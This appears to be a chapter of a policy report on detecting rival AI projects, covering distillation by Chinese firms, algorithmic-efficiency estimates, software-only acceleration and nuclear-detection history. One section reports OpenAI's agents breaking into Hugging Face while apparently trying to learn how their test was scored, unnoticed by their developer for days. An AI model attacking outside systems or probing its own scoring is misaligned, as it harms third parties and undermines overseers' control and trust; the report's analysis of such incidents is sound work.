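Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Companies often use this standard technique to make cheaper versions of their own models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models without permission. The agencies say the companies had drawn billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with Beijing's knowledge. They call this distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it makes training a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

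If they are right, a good Chinese model is weaker evidence of its maker's skill than it seems. Suppose Meridia's new model is six months behind Norvia's best. Meridia's researchers might have worked out the methods themselves, and could then overtake Norvia with more chips or a new idea. Or they might have learned mostly from Norvian models, and would then find it much harder to surpass them. Tests of the model might not show which happened. The difference matters for predicting Meridia's progress but has little bearing on the harm the model could do today.

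Distillation also affects what analysts infer from spending. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million helped persuade many people that a frontier project could be tiny. The CISA advisory disputes that figure because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If China is only about six months behind with a sixteenth of America's computing power, as 80,000 Hours estimates, distillation could partly explain how it stays so close.

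How much distillation has contributed is disputed. Beijing rejects the accusations and says many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute called them "still contested allegations". The blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly helped Kimi K3 but falls far short of explaining all its gains. He thinks many of them came from the model's size, which at 2.8 trillion parameters is larger than that of any earlier open model.

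The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. This is plausible, because a distilled model can learn only from the answers it gets, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for exploits. The institutes had switched those safeguards off for their comparison. But if Zhipu, another of the six companies, could match Mythos Preview on exploits two months later, then either a distilled model can do better at exploits than Kimi K3 did, or Zhipu has skills of its own.

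Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests on to Claude, The Korea Times reports. If this is true, a foreign agency that tests a Chinese model through its maker's website might actually be testing an American one. Testers can avoid this by downloading the weights and running the model themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but they can't do this with a closed model.

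Distillation requests also give American companies evidence of what their rivals are working on. If Zhipu sends millions of requests for worked reasoning, it is presumably trying to improve its model's reasoning. The agencies recommend closer checks on accounts that run day and night, and suggest giving suspected distillers altered answers or quietly switching them to a weaker model. These measures might slow the Chinese companies down, but they would also encourage them to disguise their requests better, leaving American analysts with less evidence.

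### The break-in at Hugging Face

Outsiders can also learn about an AI project from what its systems do to other people's computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI apparently did not know it was responsible until 20 July, when it found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

A foreign analyst could have inferred from the disclosure that somebody had AI agents capable of attacking a well-known technology company, but not whose agents they were or whether a government had ordered the attack. METR, which investigated afterwards, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored. This would have been almost impossible to guess from outside, and a victim that was also a military target might have assumed a much worse motive.

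A developer may therefore fail to observe its own project for a while, but one test at one company does not show that developers are usually ignorant of what their systems do. The company identified the agents within days of the disclosure, and investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened from the agents' messages and files. A spy with access to those files and messages might, in principle, have noticed the attack before OpenAI's managers did, but only by knowing that the records were worth reading, and OpenAI's own staff had missed them.

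### What China is trying to build

Capability is only part of what makes a project dangerous, so an American analyst also wants to know whether Beijing is pursuing artificial general intelligence. One view is that it is not, and mainly wants cheap, useful AI throughout its economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives some support to this view, saying that industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus have led Chinese developers to race "along other axes of progress". So does Delaney's observation that influential Chinese figures seem more doubtful about large language models.

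Official statements can be read in several ways. China's top leaders want to speed up AI development and become technologically self-reliant, but they also want to control the risks. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The House Homeland Security Committee reads this as a plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, though its report is a political document that argues for countermeasures. A government could want such influence whether or not it wanted AGI.

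Qian, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, warns against treating China's stated ambitions as achievements or its resources as useful capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power does not replace the advanced chips it lacks. She thinks American fear of losing a race makes people too ready to accept selective evidence that China is winning. Her warning is mainly about exaggerating what China can do, and it does not prove that China's aims are modest.

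The trouble is that China's behaviour would look similar under either aim. A government that did not want AGI would promote practical applications and efficient models. One that did want it but was short of chips might do the same, either to make the best of what it had or to avoid alarming Washington. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 per cent belief that Beijing is pursuing AGI. He thinks it would emphasise applications with 90 per cent probability if it were not, and 70 per cent if it were. Having seen that emphasis, he should lower his estimate to

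(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 25 per cent.

An analyst trying to judge whether China's government is pursuing AGI would learn little from more speeches about factories and hospitals, because they all come from the same policy. The analyst would learn more if Beijing moved a large share of the country's scarce chips to one project, or if leading researchers suddenly stopped publishing. Private companies make the judgment harder, since one of them could pursue AGI without the government having decided to.

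## Algorithmic breakthroughs and software-only acceleration

Somebody might notice the deliveries if Beijing moved its scarce chips to one project, but satellites, customs records and power meters would show no change if a Chinese laboratory found a better way to train models on the chips it already had.

### Why a better algorithm leaves so little trace

Developers used to make their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind worked out a better balance, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) credits with a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency. To adopt it, a laboratory mainly has to change the size of its model and the amount of training text.

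Suppose Meridia makes a change worth that much. Its 100,000 chips still carry out 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days and draw 100 megawatts, but training an equally capable model under the old recipe would have taken about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Norvia could calculate Meridia's training compute correctly and still badly underestimate the model's capabilities.

Most advances are much smaller. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent, as Whitfill and Wu note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). About 69 successive cuts of that size would halve the training time. A laboratory could pull ahead through many small advances, none of which a spy would think worth reporting.

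Some progress does leave documents behind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, part of what looks like clever programming is the work of people who write and check training examples. Some of them work for outside suppliers, which send invoices and advertise for staff. A foreign agency that would miss three researchers finding a better formula might notice a laboratory suddenly hiring hundreds of chemists to write exam questions.

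### The surprise over DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether the industry would need so many chips. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, as did many leading American AI developers, according to the Cipher Brief report that Arnold quotes in AI Frontiers.

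DeepSeek had given a good deal of public warning before it released R1. In February 2024 it described the reinforcement learning method that it later used to train R1. In November it put a preview of R1 on its website and claimed scores close to those of OpenAI's o1-preview on hard mathematics problems. In late December it released DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built R1, with a technical report. DeepSeek wrote in the report that it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, gave the disputed cost of $5.6 million, and explained that V3 had learned some of its reasoning from an R1 model.

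By New Year an analyst could have known that R1 existed, that an early version was good at mathematics, and that DeepSeek needed few chips for a final training run. She could not have known R1's final scores, or how far reinforcement learning had improved it without human examples, which DeepSeek explained only on release. A source inside the company might have supplied both a few weeks earlier. Intelligence collection was therefore incomplete, but inattention seems to have been the bigger failure.

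This is easier to say in hindsight. Alibaba also released a reasoning model that November, and an agency that warned about every impressive Chinese claim would have raised many false alarms. The developers' surprise is more worrying than the officials'. Developers could understand DeepSeek's papers better than most intelligence officers could, and had a commercial reason to read them, yet many still misjudged the company.

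Satellites would probably not have revealed DeepSeek's final training run. At the rate used for Meridia's small sites, its 2,048 chips would draw less than 3 megawatts, well below the size at which observers can reliably identify a data centre. DeepSeek must have used other chips for experiments, but the final run could have fitted into an ordinary building.

People still argue about how DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists this among several debates that depend on how fast AI software improves.

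### How fast algorithms improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the most widely used estimate, found that algorithmic efficiency in pre-training improved by roughly 3x a year from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer needs a third as much training compute as the year before to reach the same level of capability. The paper found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up during those years, but its method could not detect small changes in pace.

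Several other estimates are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this estimate with Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x and an estimate of about 3x based on the falling price of using open models. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x, so a cautious observer could reasonably assume 6x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many tests on one scale and finds somewhat faster progress than earlier studies did.

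MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, between 16x and 60x. For each level of capability, it takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to them.

MIRI counts post-training as well as pre-training. This probably explains only part of the gap, because Cunningham and colleagues list two other estimates for the whole process, 3.5x and 10x. The choice of models may matter more. MIRI measures catch-up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that another has already reached. A follower knows that the goal is possible, can read what the leader has published and may be able to train on outputs from the leader's model. The line also depends on outside estimates of training compute, which have been uncertain since 2024, and on test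 scores, which a developer can raise by training for the tests.

Gains from better algorithms also depend on the size of the training run. The most widely used estimate implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000x over a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested individual improvements and found that many of the most valuable ones help large runs much more than small ones. For a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, the whole decade's gain may have been only 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would have delivered through better hardware. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the same research, suggests that apparent algorithmic progress may largely result from developers using more computing power.

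If so, small projects have gained much less from better algorithms than the averages suggest. But a covert project that trained a frontier model in two years' time would still need a very large run by these standards, so it would probably get most of the benefit. It would also be a follower, so the catch-up rate matters most for detecting it, and that rate is the least certain.

### The same run in a smaller building

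Take the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that 100,000 H100s could finish in about 145 days. If efficiency improves by 3x a year, then in two years the same result needs

5 × 10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s carry out 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They would need about 160 days for the smaller run and almost four years for the original.

| Yearly gain | Training compute needed in two years | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 145 days |
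|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1,450 days | 100,000 |
| 3x | 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 160 days | 11,000 |
| 6x | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 40 days | 2,800 |
| 16x | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 days | 390 |
| 60x | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 10 hours | 28 |

The last row is hard to believe. It would mean that an office with 28 chips could soon reproduce a model that takes an entire campus today, and a trend measured over two years of unusually rapid progress is weak evidence for that. But even at 3x, a project that satellites could hardly miss now would shrink in two years to about the size at which they start to miss projects. At 6x, it would be well below that size.

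By then, the model would no longer be the best in the world, because competitors with large data centres would have used the same improvements to train better ones. A model that can help design a pathogen would still be dangerous even if a rival had a better one. But a state hoping to dominate its rivals would need to be ahead of them, and a small hidden site would probably not get ahead just by repeating their old work.

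The falling need for compute also affects some controls more than others. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips and monitoring declared data centres could work at almost any size, though at greater cost, and that the search for hidden sites breaks down first. They leave open whether governments could slow the fall in compute needs, for instance by restricting research.

A hidden project would also need the better algorithms. It could use published ones freely, but if the leading laboratories keep theirs secret, it would have to steal them or rediscover them by running experiments on its own few chips. Secrecy in American laboratories may therefore make a small Chinese project less capable, but it would not make the project easier to find.

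### When software speeds up its own improvement

AI systems that do AI research could make algorithms improve faster than they have in the past. Software-only acceleration would mean that progress keeps speeding up while the stock of chips stays the same. Economists describe it with an equation they also use for other kinds of research:

d*A*/d*t* = *δR*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*).

Here *A* is the level of the software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a chip, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast that level rises. *R* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant that sets the units. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by only about 1.5. The exponent *β* measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the software improves.

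Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software gets twice as much work out of each chip, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of the software:

growth rate ∝ *A*^(*λ*−*β*).

If *λ* is greater than *β*, better software makes growth faster. If it is smaller, growth slows down even though AI is doing all the work. The condition for acceleration is therefore that

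*r* = *λ*/*β* > 1.

The ratio *r* is how many times the software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought used a ratio of this kind to ask whether fully automated AI research would accelerate.

Suppose Meridia's software takes six months to double the first time, and *λ* is 0.6. If *β* is 0.5, then *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before, so the tenth takes a little over three months. If *β* is 0.75, then *r* is 0.8 and the tenth doubling takes 15 months. Norvia might be unable to tell these two cases apart for the first year or so, even if it could read all of Meridia's test results.

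Estimates of *r* are close to 1, the threshold above which software progress would accelerate on its own, so they don't settle whether it would. Cunningham and colleagues compare how fast efficiency has grown with how fast laboratories have added researchers and computing power. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts *r* at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

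The simple equation assumes that enough mediocre researchers equal one brilliant one, but Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model adds a second condition, that AI must take over more kinds of research task quickly enough to keep the remaining human work from limiting progress. He estimates that this is probably happening fast enough, with a value of 3.45 where anything above 1 is sufficient, though the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

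When he draws values at random from the uncertain ranges, software-only acceleration occurs in 49 per cent of cases. It never occurs in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration happens, more than learning all his other inputs together. A foreign intelligence service could count every chip in a laboratory and still not know this rate, and the laboratory might not know it precisely either.

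Cunningham and colleagues offer a test that uses the laboratory's own experience. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep progress accelerating when *r* is about 1, a 4.5-point gain would have to at least double the laboratory's research output, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers report that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Even if the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, the increase would be only about 9 per cent per point.

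On this evidence, self-sustaining acceleration has not begun. Passing the test would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and expect the gain from each point to be rising.

### If experiments need more chips

The equation leaves out the chips that researchers use to test their ideas. In a laboratory with a million AI researchers and too few chips, many experiments would have to wait. If that limit is strict, software-only acceleration stalls, which would help an observer who can count chips but cannot read code.

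Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how strictly computing power limits AI research. They define *σ* as how easily a laboratory can replace computing power with thinking. If *σ* is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by designing them better or running smaller ones. If it is below 1, they cannot do so for long. Progress would then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that human researchers alone could have set off an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

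Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research computing from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the laboratories bought much more of it per employee. On a simple reading, computing and researchers are easy to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, of 2.58. But the models were also growing, so an experiment near the frontier needed more computing each year and became more expensive relative to a researcher. When Whitfill and Wu count these frontier experiments instead of raw computing, *σ* falls to about zero, which would mean that more thinking without more experiments achieves nothing.

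The data can't show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, and the headcounts mix researchers with other staff. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every laboratory spent a third as much on research computing as on training in every year, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

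Other work gives some support to the stricter limit. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago, found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing to find and check. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such algorithms may be no use until a developer has enough chips to run them. They also suggest, less reassuringly, that developers may have found methods that suit large computers because they kept buying large computers, and might find other methods if they had to manage with less.

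A limit on experiments would slow acceleration but not necessarily make it visible. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. A laboratory like that can reassign a huge number of chips to AI researchers and their experiments without buying more. An observer might notice if the laboratory took chips away from its customers, who would complain about slower service or higher prices.

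If the laboratory did need more chips, it would have to buy them and secure power for them, which leaves traces. But the world's AI computing capacity already grows about 3.3x a year, and every large laboratory is expanding, so one more data center would not stand out. Growth in chips would be more revealing at a project with no customers, because customer demand could not explain it.

The limit would hurt a small covert project most, because it could run few experiments near the frontier. Acceleration is therefore more likely to begin in a large laboratory whose location is well known. Observers would have difficulty learning that its research had sped up.

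A speed-up could also be temporary. Suppose a training run uses half its computing on one process and half on another, and AI improves the first until it needs almost no computing. The run becomes about twice as efficient, then stops improving until somebody works on the second process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. A foreign agency that learned of one halfway through might report a runaway acceleration when the gains were about to end.

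A rival could also make the opposite mistake and miss the acceleration entirely if it watched for effects on the economy. AI may get better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, before it gets better at most other work.

### What the laboratories report, and what a rival learns

The best public evidence on automated research comes from the companies doing it. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of their 2026 figures. Anthropic reports that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

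These figures show that the laboratories use AI much more than before, but not how much faster they make discoveries. A programmer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, and a 100-fold rise means little if the starting share was tiny. People are also poor judges of their own speed. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but an earlier METR experiment with experienced programmers found that AI had slowed them down.

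Outsiders can check some of this. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a study of the code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. The increase is large, but it is for one product, and writing a programming tool is different from finding a better way to train models.

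Benchmark results conflict on whether any of this has made AI improve faster. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Epoch's figures deserve more trust because Anthropic has an interest in the result, but Anthropic knows more about its own models, and Epoch's figures cover only models that outsiders can test.

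Published figures mainly help a rival decide when to look harder. An analyst in Beijing can use Anthropic's fourfold gain in the 15 per cent test as easily as an American economist can. If the company later reported a much larger gain, he would have reason to ask his agents about it, though he would learn very little from the figures about how to copy the work. But the company might be reporting a large gain to impress investors, and it could stop reporting, just as it could stop releasing models, once its work became dangerous.

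California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models used internally, but neither state requires figures on automated research, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute wants companies to publish far more, including how much their internal models outperform their public ones and how often people review AI's work. It thinks the risk of helping China is manageable because the leading laboratories in both countries probably understand the general science already, and its proposal would let companies withhold specific breakthroughs.

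That seems reasonable for totals and trends. Publishing them could even calm a rival, if they showed that acceleration had not begun and the rival believed them. Detailed accounts of which research tasks AI does well would be more useful to a competitor, which could use them to decide where to put its own effort.

All of these figures come from American companies, so they help Beijing more than Washington. The Institute for Progress wants the NSA, CIA and FBI to set up a joint organisation that would spy on Chinese AI companies, their managers and lead researchers, their computer systems and the officials who regulate them, and warn the government of imminent danger. Cunningham and colleagues would most like laboratories to disclose how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how the research budget divides between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.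 An American intelligence officer with a source inside a Chinese laboratory could usefully ask for the same information.

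## What the record of detecting nuclear programmes shows

Intelligence agencies have searched for secret nuclear programmes since the Second World War, and historians can now compare many of their estimates with what the programmes were really doing. These comparisons are probably the best available evidence on whether states notice a rival's dangerous project in time. They may overstate how well states would detect an AI project, though, because the physics of a bomb gives observers clues that an AI project does not.

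### What gives a nuclear programme away

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, usually plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the fissile isotope, and weapon designers typically want about 90 per cent. Most states that enrich uranium today spin uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel to extract it.

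Reprocessing and enrichment plants leave traces that few other activities produce. Reprocessing releases the radioactive gas krypton-85, and enrichment deposits specks of uranium on walls and clothes. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory can measure how highly enriched a single speck is. In 2003 Iran refurbished a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples there, but they still found specks of highly enriched uranium.

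Inspectors can also weigh fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, uses a unit called the significant quantity. This is roughly the amount a state might be able to make a bomb from, allowing for losses in manufacture. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives it as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency defines highly enriched uranium as uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more.

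The agency also has goals for how soon its inspectors should notice that a state has diverted that much. An older copy of its glossary, held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months if the material is still inside used reactor fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. These goals apply where the agency has not yet concluded that the state has no undeclared material. They roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency assumes the state has already built the workshops and tested everything except the fissile core.

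Weighing nuclear material can miss large losses in a big plant. If a reprocessing plant separated 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could go missing within the margin of error. Inspectors can also weigh only what a state has declared, so intelligence agencies have had to find undeclared material.

### How the secrets came out

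| Activity | Began | Outsiders learned of it | Time undetected | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (to the Soviet Union) | August 1942 | Soviet agents already had reports on British bomb research | Almost none | People |
| First Soviet test | 29 August 1949 | 3 September 1949 | Five days | Air filters |
| Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu | 1978 | November 1983 | Five years | Argentina announced it |
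| Iraq's enrichment programme | About 1982 | June 1991 | Nine years | A defector, then inspectors |
| India's preparations for its 1998 tests | About April 1998 | 11 May 1998 | About a month | The explosions |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | 2000 or 2001 | August 2002 | One to two years | An exile group, then satellite images |
| Syria's reactor at al-Kibar | About 2001 | March 2007 | About six years | Stolen photographs |
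| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009, and earlier in secret | Three years at most | Western intelligence services, by several methods |

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and the Soviet Union found out about it while Germany learned very little. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, was passing information to Moscow before he reached the laboratory at Los Alamos, where other Soviet agents also worked. Another physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, suspected that somebody was building a bomb, and warned Stalin in 1942. Germany learned so little that its captured nuclear scientists at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima. Hendrycks may be right that nobody could hide such a project from satellites today, but the Manhattan Project shows that a huge workforce does not guarantee discovery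 by every rival.

The Americans then badly misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* records that intelligence agencies gave 1953 as the most probable date, while Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted 20 years and President Truman said "never". The air filters described by the Modern War Institute revealed the mistake within days, but only after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, so the United States had had four years to estimate the date correctly.

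Iraq's programme shows that a state can escape detection when observers look for the wrong machines. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to electromagnetic separation, a method of enriching uranium that the Americans had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient. Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive it. After the Gulf War of 1991, an Iraqi defector described the equipment, and inspectors soon photographed some of it being carried away on lorries.

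Twelve years later the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. Most American agencies had judged in October 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because it had bought aluminium tubes that they took for centrifuge parts. The American team that searched the country after the invasion concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. Saddam Hussein had helped mislead the agencies by staying vague about his weapons in order to deter Iran. Analysts had also been embarrassed in 1991 to learn that they had missed the programme, and they did not want to miss it again.

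India surprised the same agencies twice. Before India's first nuclear explosion, in May 1974, British intelligence promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test, though it admitted that India could prepare a mere demonstration at short notice. Neither British nor American intelligence gave any warning. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* found that both had assumed India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had said openly that it did not think a peaceful explosion would break its agreements.

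In 1995, satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at India's desert test range. The American ambassador showed Indian officials the evidence, and India held off. But Indian engineers also learned what the satellites could see. In 1998 they worked largely at night and put vehicles back in their usual places by morning. Washington learned of the tests only when they happened, although the governing party had promised in its election manifesto to make India a nuclear power. Using the intelligence to stop the 1995 test probably made the 1998 tests harder to detect.

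Satellites photographed Syria's reactor building years before anyone could identify it. The Syrians had built extra walls and a roof around the reactor to disguise its shape, and an unfuelled reactor emits no radiation. In March 2007, according to press accounts, Israeli agents copied photographs of the interior from the computer of a Syrian nuclear official visiting Vienna. The Jewish Policy Center, an advocacy group, writes that the Israeli intelligence "blindsided" the Bush administration. Israel bombed the site on 6 September, shortly before the reactor could have started. The building had been visible for about six years, but Israel knew enough to act for only the last six months. Norvia was in a similar position with the Meridian data centre.

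According to Bollfrass, only about a dozen people in Argentina knew of the whole enrichment project. The CIA claimed in 1985 that it had known of the plant since 1981, although its earlier assessments did not mention it. A possible explanation comes from a former Argentine official, who said that the American embassy's nuclear attaché had asked to inspect the site because of satellite images, and that the Argentines arranged a false visit in which "everything was camouflaged". The attaché left without talking to anyone.

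In Iran, human sources and satellite images worked better together. Iran's large nuclear programme has been public knowledge since 2002, according to a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In August of that year an exile group named the site at Natanz but described it as a plant for making reactor fuel. Independent researchers then used commercial satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant. American agencies apparently knew about it already, and the source of the exiles' information remains disputed. American, British and French intelligence watched construction at Fordow for some time before their governments announced the discovery in September 2009. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only days earlier, seemingly because it realised that others knew.

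In these cases, sensors detected the explosions, and human sources usually revealed what the plants were for. This division is rough, because governments may credit a satellite to protect an agent, or an exile group to protect both. The table also leaves out programmes that nobody has discovered, so its detection times probably understate how long detection usually takes. Even so, outsiders found Natanz, al-Kibar and Fordow before any of them had produced fissile material. Outsiders took nine years to uncover Iraq's programme, and inspectors got in only because Iraq had lost a war.

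### How often analysts were right

Political scientists have scored the estimates more systematically, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

*Misestimation* (2014), by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, examines American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. An earlier conference version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), reports that the United States overestimated these programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. *Weapons grade*, Koch's 2010 profile of Montgomery, puts the overestimates at nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery and Mount blame government policy more than anything else for the errors. For instance, warnings about North Korea became more ominous in the early 2000s as Washington became more hostile to it.

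Bollfrass went through American, British and German archives and reached almost the opposite conclusion. He wrote for the political science site Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He found that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to get the bomb. Close to 80 per cent of those he could test were correct. American agencies were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but improved after learning from their failures.

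The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Montgomery and Mount looked only at states that seemed to be trying to get nuclear weapons, and gave each country's programme an overall verdict. Miller and Bollfrass counted individual assessments, many of them correct judgements that a country had no weapons programme or had not yet decided whether to build weapons. Such judgements can greatly raise an agency's score. Suppose an agency assesses 32 countries every year for ten years. Thirty have no weapons programme, and two run secret ones for the last five years. If the agency reports "no programme" every time, it misses both programmes, but 310 of its 320 reports, or 97 per cent, are right.

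A state watching for a dangerous AI project gets few of these easy answers, since it has only one or two serious rivals. Montgomery and Mount's figures therefore fit its situation better, though they cover only 16 cases and depend on judgments about what each state was really doing.

Forecasts of dates were less accurate than descriptions of the present. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveyed decades of predictions about the spread of nuclear weapons and found persistent errors, mostly on the pessimistic side. The Jewish Policy Center claims that American intelligence has never accurately predicted when a hostile state would go nuclear. Bollfrass is less critical, noting that for decades American analysts were roughly right about when North Korea would be able to hit the American mainland, even though they missed particular tests. For a government deciding whether to sabotage a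 project this year, particular dates matter more than a roughly correct long-range forecast.

Some of Bollfrass's other findings suggest that an AI project will be hard to judge from outside. Analysts usually described a country's current equipment accurately, and knowing more about the equipment helped. More information about intentions did not reliably help, partly because leaders may not have decided yet. Agencies also did worse on larger and more complicated programmes. They tended to overestimate a country's progress when they believed it was in an arms race, and the United States and China both believe there is an arms race in AI.

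He also found that analysts overcorrected. After missing India's 1974 explosion, Western agencies portrayed India as keener to build an arsenal than it was, much as the 1991 failure in Iraq preceded the 2003 false alarm there. If American agencies were slow to notice DeepSeek, they may likewise be too ready to believe the next report of a Chinese breakthrough.

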